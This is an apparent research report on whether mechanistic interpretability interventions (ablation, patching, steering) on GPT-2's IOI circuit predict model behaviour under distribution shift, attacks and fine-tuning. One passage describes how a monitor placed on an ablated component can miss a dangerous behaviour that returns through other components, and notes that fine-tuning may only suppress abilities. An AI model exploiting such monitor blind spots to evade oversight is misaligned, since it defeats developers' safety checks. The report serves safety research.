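# Do interpretability interventions match the changes that AI models meet in deployment?

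## Ablation, patching and the changes a deployed model meets

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its main experimental method is intervention, which means running the network on an input, overwriting some of the numbers it computes along the way, and observing what happens to the output. A part of the network presumably contributes to an ability if overwriting that part destroys the ability, and presumably doesn't if overwriting it has no effect. Researchers have used this method to study how language models recall facts and why they refuse certain requests.

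Much of the interest in such explanations comes from AI safety. A company that releases a model wants to know how it will behave on untested inputs, when people try to make it fail, and after further training. Nobody overwrites the model's internal numbers in these situations, so it is an open question how much the laboratory experiments reveal about them.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network outputs while processing an input. They change with every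 input, while the network's weights, learned during training, stay the same.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix transformed information from those positions. The MLP applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge.

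Heads and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Sums are convenient for experiments because a researcher can take one term out, put another in, and let the rest of the network run as usual. But a later layer takes the total as input, so its response to one term can depend on all the others.

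A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single connection between two parts. A circuit is a small set of components said to carry out one task.

A head or a neuron is sometimes too coarse a unit to intervene on, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has numbers. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the text that triggers it, and can intervene on that direction alone. But in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found these directions no better than plain neurons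 at locating the variables that a model computes with.

### Four replacement values

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". To test whether a certain attention head supplies the name, a researcher can run the model up to that head, replace the head's output with other numbers, and let the later layers compute from there. The experiment tests different things depending on which numbers the researcher puts in.

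Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and is the easiest kind of ablation to carry out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI task, explains that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant background. Zeroing the component removes that background along with the information the component carries. Zero ablation gave noisy results in the paper's experiments.

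Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference dataset. Averaging removes information that varies across the dataset and keeps information that stays constant, so the choice of dataset determines what the experiment deletes. They averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in this place but removes the information about which name occurred twice. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would also have kept the information that *some* name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them.

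Mean ablation can still insert a value that the component never takes. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) repeat a simple example in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, in which a component's activations lie on a circle and their mean lies at the centre, where no activation falls. Resample ablation avoids this problem, at least for the single component, by inserting the activation from another input, often one drawn at random. A single draw is weak evidence, so researchers average the effects of many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from inserting the average activation. The two methods can give different results where the later computation is nonlinear.

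Counterfactual patching is the most selective of the four. The replacement activations come from a paired input that differs from the original in one chosen way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same prompt about the Louvre identifies the parts that process the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian translation identifies the parts that process the language. In the IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses who receives the drink, while changing it to a third name removes the repetition. Patching with these two changes can identify different components. The method misses any part whose activations are the same on both prompts, even if that part is important.

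The literature uses the terms "ablation" and "patching" loosely. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat resample ablation and activation patching as the same thing, and they found that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on details of the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that papers still often leave such choices implicit. An intervention may also produce an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike those the model reaches on ordinary inputs. Grant and Han (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common techniques often do this.

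### Direction, steering and scoring

With two paired inputs, a researcher can patch in either direction. Noising means putting an activation from the counterfactual run into the normal run and seeing what breaks, to look for components that are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising means putting an activation from the normal run into the counterfactual run, to look for components that are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

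Noising and denoising can find different parts of the same circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In both, component C produces the output from components A and B. If C needs both A and B, noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still wrong, and the same holds for B, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of A and B, the results swap. Noising A alone does nothing, because B still works, while denoising A alone restores the behaviour. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components.

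Steering adds to an activation instead of overwriting it. Researchers usually start with two contrasting sets of texts, such as replies that stand by a correct medical judgement and replies that abandon it to please the user. They record the residual stream at one layer for each set and subtract one set's average from the other's. The difference is a fixed direction called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it at every step of generation pushes the model towards one kind of reply. Steering is gentler than ablation in that it preserves the original activation, but harsher in that the multiple can be arbitrarily large.

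All of these experiments need a measure of how much the output changes. For tasks with two competing answers, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit (its score) minus the competing answer's. In the IOI sentence, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general prediction that a name comes next. The logit difference also registers partial effects that don't change which answer scores higher.

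Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In a counterfactual run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so damage that makes its output more uniform moves the logit difference up towards zero. If the normal run has a logit difference of +3 and the counterfactual run −3, a patch that leaves the model favouring neither answer gives 0, which looks like half a recovery.

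To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything *outside* it and see how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result faithfulness. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond what the fully ablated model does anyway, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1, faithfulness is 2/3, whereas the plain ratio of circuit to model would give 3/4. Both formulas appear in the literature under the same name. Neither has a ceiling at 1, since a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can beat the full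 model.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The IOI task has become a standard test case, and researchers mostly study it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but it handles the task well. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. It scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Overall accuracy is lower and depends on the prompts and the scoring. Mueller and colleagues report 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

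A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this, with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. They traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves the first component's other effects alone.

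Three *Name Mover* heads have the strongest direct effect on the right answer. They act at the end of the sentence, attend to the earlier names, and copy the name they attend to into the output. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

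Without the four *S-Inhibition* heads (the S stands for subject), the Name Movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and send a signal that lowers the Name Movers' attention to "John". The signal carries the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more. Other heads earlier in the network detect the repetition.

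Wang and colleagues discovered the *Backup Name Mover* heads by accident. They ablated all the Name Movers at once, to make sure they had missed no copies, and expected the ability to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that do not normally move the name to the output were now doing so. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The ablation had changed the mechanism it was supposed to measure, so a researcher who looked only at the 5% would have wrongly concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

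The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's, when the other heads were mean-ablated and the MLP layers were left intact. This was measured only on sentences from the 15 templates and with one method of replacing the other heads.

### Three changes after release

Here, a deployment change is one of three things. *Distribution shift* means that the model receives kinds of input unlike those researchers studied it on. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has chosen because it makes the model fail. *Fine-tuning* is further training, by the developer or anyone else with access to the weights.

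*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a single notation for these changes and laboratory interventions, which makes it easy to see how different the operations are. The expression $\mathrm{do}(v = v')$ means setting a target $v$ to the value $v'$, where the target can be the input, an activation, a learned feature or the weights. A looser form of the notation covers steering and fine-tuning, which alter a target without fixing its value.

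An ablation changes a model's activations at a site the researcher chose. The input and weights stay the same, and every component upstream of the site computes what it would have computed anyway. The later layers then receive one altered term among unaltered ones, a combination that may never occur in deployment.

A new input changes activations throughout the network together. All of them are computed from the same text with the same weights, so the network can reach the resulting state without intervention, however strange it is. For example, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the IOI prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then wrongly scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added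 length did not cause the errors.

That result supports both sides of the transfer question. Wang and colleagues devised the prompts because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, and the failure they expected occurred, which counts in favour of the circuit. But the S-Inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary", a pattern the researchers' analysis had not covered, and they conceded that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

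Adversarial inputs change the network in the same way as any other input, but attackers select them because they make the model fail. Interpretability scores are mostly averages, which can hide such failures. Even on the ordinary IOI sentences, an error rate of 0.7% over 100,000 examples means the model ranks the wrong name first in about 700 sentences. An attacker would look for those sentences, and the mean logit difference of 3.56 does not reveal them.

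Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Given the same text, a component may then produce a different output, and a later layer may respond differently even to an unchanged output. The component a researcher identified may no longer do the same job. This matters in practice because much of a model's safe behaviour comes from fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe work suggesting that such training often suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them, and that later training on an unrelated task can bring them back.

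### An offset that moves

An invented example shows how a finding can be right and still mislead. Suppose an attention head encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It outputs 10 + 2 for singular subjects and 10 − 2 for plural ones. The 10 is an offset that carries no information. The next layer subtracts 10 and treats a positive result as singular and a negative result as plural. Half the sentences in the study have singular subjects, so the head's average output is 10. The table gives the number left after the subtraction.

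| Condition | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +2 | −2 |
| Zero ablation | −10 | −10 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | +2 or −2 at random | +2 or −2 at random |
| Counterfactual patching | −2 | +2 |
| New kind of text, no intervention | +5 | +1 |

All four interventions disturb the reading, and a researcher would rightly conclude that the head carries grammatical number. Zero ablation also produces −10, a value never seen in use, and the next layer then reads every subject as firmly plural. This happens because the offset is missing, so it is not evidence about grammar.

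Now the model is given a new kind of text, perhaps legal contracts, in which the offset rises to 13. The head outputs 15 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones. After the subtraction these become +5 and +1. Both are positive, so the model treats every subject as singular. None of the four interventions produced this failure. Zero ablation made the model treat every subject as plural, and counterfactual patching made it treat plurals as singular but also singulars as plural.

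Part of the original conclusion still holds, because the head separates the two cases by the same 4 units as before. But the unstated assumption that the next layer would still respond correctly to this difference fails. If a researcher repeated the counterfactual patch on the contracts, the number would move between +5 and +1, so the head's effect on that continuous scale would be as large as before. The final verdict, singular or plural, would not change, and a researcher who measured only the verdict might decide that the head no longer performed its function.

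The other deployment changes can cause the same failure. Fine-tuning that lowers the subtracted constant from 10 to 7 gives +5 and +1 on the old text. An attacker can cause the failure with any wording that raises the offset by more than 2. Steering could have reproduced the failure exactly by adding 3 to the head's output, but only a researcher who already suspected the offset would have thought to try it.

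The offsets in real networks aren't labelled, so it is hard to tell in advance which part of a finding will survive. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that an ablation that made attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar data by just 0.6% on average but had substantial effects outside the training distribution. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Someone who saw only the result on familiar data would have concluded that the ablated mechanism hardly mattered.

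Safety work often depends on whether a finding holds beyond the tests that produced it, which is the hardest part to check. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for jobs such as verifying that a model *lacks* a capability and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. A developer might ablate a component, see a dangerous behaviour disappear, and release the model with a monitor attached to that component. The developer is then assuming that the same component produces the behaviour on untested inputs, under attack, and after a customer's fine-tuning. If that assumption is wrong, the behaviour can return through other components without triggering the monitor. Developers therefore need to know which conclusions drawn from overwriting activations still hold when the input or the weights change instead.

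## What theory says an intervention can establish

A patching experiment measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in one state, but in deployment the rest of the model will often be in a different state. Whether the measurement still applies depends on how much the component's effect varies with that state, and mathematics gives partial answers that hold for any model.

### The rest of the model is part of the measurement

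*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the total effect of a cause into the parts that travel by different routes. For example, a drug might prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. In a transformer, the cause is a switch from one input to another, and the route of interest runs through one component. Everything that goes around the component is the bypass, which always exists because the residual stream carries information past every attention head and MLP layer.

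Let $a$ be the normal input, $a'$ the counterfactual input, and $M(a)$ the component's activation on $a$. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output score when the model runs on $a$ but the component has its value from $a'$. Noising measures what statisticians call the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

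In both cases the component moves between the same two values. Only the surroundings differ. The gap between the two effects is the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

Some of the literature uses "natural indirect effect" for what this report calls the pure indirect effect. Interactions are familiar in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so a single figure for alcohol's effect would have described neither group.

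Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits show how to calculate a component's effect. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the normal input and both 0 on the counterfactual one, and a logic gate combines them to produce the output. The table shows A's effect.

| Run or quantity | A | B | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, $Y(a)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
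| A noised, $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A denoised, $Y(a', M(a))$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NIE | | | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | | | 1 | 0 |
| INT | | | −1 | 1 |

So NIE = PIE + INT becomes 0 = 1 − 1 for the OR gate and 1 = 0 + 1 for the AND gate. Noising A does not change the OR gate's output, yet A alone would determine that output if a new kind of input switched B off.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same behavior in real heads when they ran all four conditions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with unrelated names in the counterfactual prompts. The Name Mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) had a pure effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of the model's 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.281, so its effect under noising was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Another Name Mover, head 9.6, ranked second under denoising (+1.085) but 142nd under noising (−0.473), so it appears to be among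 the model's most helpful heads in one experiment and among its most harmful in the other.

Heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. One of them, head 5.5, had a pure effect of 0.020 and a natural effect of 1.082. Its signal has almost no effect unless other heads are also processing a repeated name, which the counterfactual prompt does not contain.

Components also interact when a researcher ablates several at once. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.891. The two layers overlap in function, so each matters more when the other is ablated.

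This affects faithfulness scores too. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 logits to the right answer while the circuit was intact, and pushed 1.08 logits towards the wrong one when the circuit was ablated. A faithfulness test leaves the circuit intact, so it measures only their helpful effect. If an unusual input disabled the circuit, the same heads might make the error worse, an effect the faithfulness score doesn't measure.

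Measuring every interaction is impractical because even a set of 26 heads contains 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of two or more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, which rules out exact methods for current models. They recommend treating a large interaction as a warning that a conclusion depends on the prompt.

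### Close counterfactuals give clean estimates of small changes

The size of an interaction has an upper limit. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function by which the rest of the network turns the residual stream into the output score. Then

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

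The last factor is the maximum curvature of $\Psi$ (how fast its slope changes) over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams of the four runs. If $\Psi$ has no curvature there, a given step has the same effect wherever it starts, and the interaction is zero.

For example, let the score be $x \times y$, where the component supplies $x$ and the bypass supplies $y$. If the change of input moves $x$ from 0 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 3, the interaction is 6. If it moves both half as far, the interaction is 1.5, a quarter as large, even though the function's curvature is the same.

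Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues fit this. They ranked the attention heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the counterfactual changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. For the IOI task with the two names swapped, it was 0.919. With unrelated names, which change the prompt much more, it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A researcher using the unrelated-names prompts on GPT-2 medium would therefore get nearly unrelated rankings from the two patching directions.

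Many of the models that researchers use to check their methods have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles a human-written program into a transformer, so the correct explanation is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects are mostly additive. A discovery method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions that distort the rankings in GPT-2.

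Always choosing close counterfactuals can make researchers miss relevant components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the IOI prompt, the interactions nearly vanished and noising agreed with denoising. But noising also left all four induction heads, which help process the repeated name, out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, had ranked second with the more distant counterfactual. A prompt with swapped names still has a repeated name, so the experiment never changes what those heads respond to.

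Close pairs therefore give clean estimates, but only of the effects of small changes. In deployment, a new document type or a jailbreak may move both the component and its bypass much further than swapping two names does. A small interaction on close pairs is weak evidence about such cases, because small changes keep the bound small even if the function is sharply curved. A small interaction between very different inputs would be stronger evidence, but it would cover only the region between the four runs, where positive and negative curvature can cancel. Fine-tuning changes $\Psi$ itself, so any bound calculated beforehand no longer applies.

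### States that single-site patching never visits

The interaction with the whole bypass treats the rest of the model as a single unit. Researchers use circuit diagrams to make more specific claims, such as that one head feeds another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head whose patching moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still contribute 0.5 after an upstream head had changed. Researchers generally cannot answer this by patching one head at a time, however many replacement values they try.

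Suppose head A feeds head B, and summarise each head's output by one number, $a$ and $b$. In the normal run $a = 1$, and B simply copies A, so $b = a$. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes and follows it, which gives states such as (3, 3). When the researcher patches B, A stays at 1, which gives states such as (1, 3). Now take two hypotheses about the output:

$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + (a-1)(b-a).$$

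The extra term is zero when $b = a$ or $a = 1$, so the hypotheses agree on every state the experiment can produce. For example, both predict 6 at (3, 3) and 4 at (1, 3). They differ at (3, 0), where the first predicts 3 and the second predicts −3.

Kadu and colleagues call the states an experiment visits its reachable set. The differences between hypotheses that vanish on all of those states form the experiment's blind space. A researcher can work out both from the recorded activations, without looking at any outputs. In deployment, the model may well enter states outside the reachable set. B reads the whole residual stream, so new text can move it independently of A, and fine-tuning can change how strongly B follows A. Either change could produce the state (3, 0).

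The blind space grows quickly with the number of heads. Suppose the hypotheses are all polynomials up to the third degree, and the connections between heads are affine, meaning a multiple plus a constant. With two heads, there are 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and patching determines 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Patching the heads jointly, using every combination of four values per head, would determine all the coefficients, but it takes 16 runs for two heads and 1,024 for five.

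These percentages describe idealised connections, not trained transformers. If the signal from A to B passes through a normalisation step, the simplest interaction that can go undetected has degree five. If it passes through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial interaction can go completely undetected. Consistent with this, Kadu and colleagues found no exact blindness in 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

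They did find that single-site patching gave weak evidence. For each run, they used the activations alone to calculate the interaction that should be hardest to see, like the extra term in the example. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger on jointly patched states than on single-site states, so its typical size was more than three times larger. In 180 runs, this ratio was also higher than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions. The runs shared prompts and tasks, and the researchers had seen the data before settling on this analysis, so the evidence is weaker than 185 independent runs would provide. More importantly, the analysis measured how visible such an interaction would be and did not test whether the models contain one.

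### A Name Mover's effect that carried over

To find out whether a real circuit contains such an interaction, Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Let A be an S-Inhibition head and B a Name Mover. Write $Y(u, v)$ for the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for each head's own output in the normal run. The Name Mover's effect with A untouched is $Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)$. With A changed it is $Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)$. The difference is

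$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0),$$

which Kadu and colleagues call the transport contrast. It has the same form as INT, with one named head in place of the entire bypass. If $T$ is zero, the Name Mover's effect carries over exactly. Ordinary single-site patching leaves out both $Y(u,v)$ and $Y(u,0)$, because B recomputes whenever A changes. Measuring $T$ takes two extra runs per state.

A Name Mover's effect, measured alone, stayed nearly the same when an S-Inhibition head was also changed. The researchers paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations passed their checks. Each of these included 256 states in which both heads were changed. In the median combination, the root-mean-square shift in the Name Mover's effect over the states was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, or about 0.007 logits. The shift could be larger in single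 states, where the largest within a combination had a median of 17.4%, and no shift exceeded about 0.30 logits.

A replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates supported this. The researchers decided in advance that the shift had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range over which the Name Mover's effect varied. All eight templates met both limits. That range was typically about 6.5 times the Name Mover's typical effect, so the second limit allowed a shift of about 6.5% of that effect.

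A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of the control heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The researchers had required every criterion to pass, so they still call the overall result exploratory. That seems too cautious about the size of the shift, which was small in both rounds. The inconclusive comparison matters instead for the claim that this pair of heads is special.

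The result's implications for deployment are less clear. The experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, which switched off the S-Inhibition heads' usual influence on where the Name Movers attend. It tested only whether the two outputs add up once they exist, and they very nearly do. In deployment, a change to an S-Inhibition head would also change the Name Mover's output, and the 2.62% doesn't include that effect.

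The finding can probably also be reconciled with the interaction of −2.281 logits that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for a Name Mover, because the experiments changed very different amounts of the model. Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the Name Mover's effect in two settings, with everything around it, including the other heads that write names, taken from a different prompt in each. An effect can persist when one head changes but not when everything around it does. New inputs are more like the second case, because they alter the whole network at once.

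There is also no easy substitute for running the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues fitted a third-degree polynomial to the single-site data and used it to predict $T$, with a median error of 7.45 logits. Guessing zero, which amounts to assuming that effects add up, gave an error of 0.010. That assumption was far more accurate here than a flexible model fitted to the wrong states, but the extra runs were needed to show this.

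### Three levels of causal claim

Even a complete set of patching runs supports only some kinds of conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its running example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
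|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal off this layer |
| Intervention | Does overwriting them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which activation would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this one run |

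Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they show more than that a layer contains information. But a successful patch doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since another set of components might do the same job, as the backup heads do in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Language models annotated the claims, humans checked some of the annotations, and the results depended heavily on the interpretation of verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

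Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims need a structural model which specifies what stays fixed, and that patching alone doesn't supply one. This standard is open to dispute because a neural network is a known function. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and, if the sampling is fixed too, see exactly what the model would have produced. This objection holds for claims about activations. It is weaker for claims about concepts, such as what a model would have done had it recognised a request as harmful, because many different activation changes might count as recognising it. Joshi and colleagues list when patching gives true counterfactuals as an open question.

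The dispute matters less for deployment than it might seem, because none of the three levels includes generalisation. Even a perfect counterfactual answer applies only to a single run, and an interventional result applies only to the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues say that extending a finding about one IOI head to all IOI-like prompts "requires transportability testing".

### When an effect holds in another population

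Transportability is the problem of when an effect measured in one population holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the average effect from Los Angeles is wrong for New York. But if the effect *at each age* is the same in both cities, the researcher can reweight:

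$$P^*(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, which the experimenter sets, $z$ is age, and the star marks New York. The first term on the right comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's age distribution, so no trial in New York is needed.

The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4 on prompts with two names and by 1 on prompts with more. If 90% of the study's prompts have two names, the average effect is 3.7. If 20% of the prompts in deployment have two names, the average effect there is 1.6. The published figure would be more than twice the effect in deployment, although every measurement behind it was correct.

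Choosing the wrong $z$ makes the calculation invalid. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a trial that records language skills instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it correlates with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, people with the same skill differ in age between the cities, so the effect at each skill level differs too. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with prompt length if long prompts contained more names in the study but not in deployment.

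To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and add an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Each *missing* arrow is an assumption that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. A set of variables is sufficient for reweighting if, once its values and the treatment are known, the remaining differences between the populations do not affect the outcome. If every variable has such an arrow, we cannot use the experiment to draw conclusions about the other population.

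Interpretability researchers start from a better position than medical researchers when the inputs are new, because the weights are the same in the study and in deployment. The network responds to any given text exactly as it did in the study, and only the mix of texts has changed. The full text of the prompt would always be a sufficient $z$, but most deployment prompts never appeared in the study, so researchers need a coarser description that still captures whatever changes the effect.

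The formula handles adversarial inputs poorly, because reweighting only produces another average, and a guarantee against attackers would need a limit that holds for every input.

In a causal diagram, fine-tuning adds arrows into the network's components because it can change how they work. If training changed only a few known parts of the network, some findings about the other parts might still hold. If it changed every layer, the theory would not justify reusing any of the findings, and the researcher would have to measure again.

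Anyone with a model's weights can often repeat an ablation on new prompts or on a fine-tuned copy, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim developed their theory for populations in which researchers can't run experiments. The theory matters most when the target isn't available yet, as with attacks nobody has devised or fine-tuning that customers haven't done, and safety claims are also most useful in those cases.

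### What ablation studies leave unchecked

According to *Variable selection for transportability* (2019), researchers who apply an effect measured in one population to another must measure and account for any characteristic that both modifies the effect and differs between the two populations. An ordinary ablation study reports an average effect over one set of prompts. It usually doesn't establish which properties of a prompt modify the effect, or how common those properties are in deployment. Researchers also don't usually check that the prompts include every relevant kind, and reweighting the results can't supply the effect for a kind they left out.

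Effects can vary a great deal even within one narrow task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the pure effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs was larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs, they could estimate each average precisely even though the effect itself was unstable. These prompts all came from the same sentence templates, so something other than the task was modifying the effect, and a different mix of prompts could change the average.

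*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found that several successful tests within the same prompts failed to predict what happened across prompts. The selected attention heads were causally important and often contained readable information about the task, and the researchers could repair behaviour within a prompt. But transferring the heads' states from one prompt to another had no effect, pushed the output the wrong way, or did no better than a control. The method could recover a known state in positive controls, so it could detect a transferable one. The study leaves open whether other components hold a reusable state.

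Some of these conditions are easier to meet if effects add up. Pearl and Bareinboim assume the worst case, in which any variable might modify any effect, but they note that more results can carry over if certain relationships don't interact. The transport contrast gives researchers a way to test whether effects add up. They came close to doing so on the Name Movers, for the heads and states that Kadu and colleagues tried.

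A more basic condition is that the study's measurements describe states the model can be in. Mean ablation can fail this condition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the pure effect and the interaction are undefined for the mean ablation in the original IOI study, because both quantities compare one real input with another.

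## Interventions that push a model into states it never reaches

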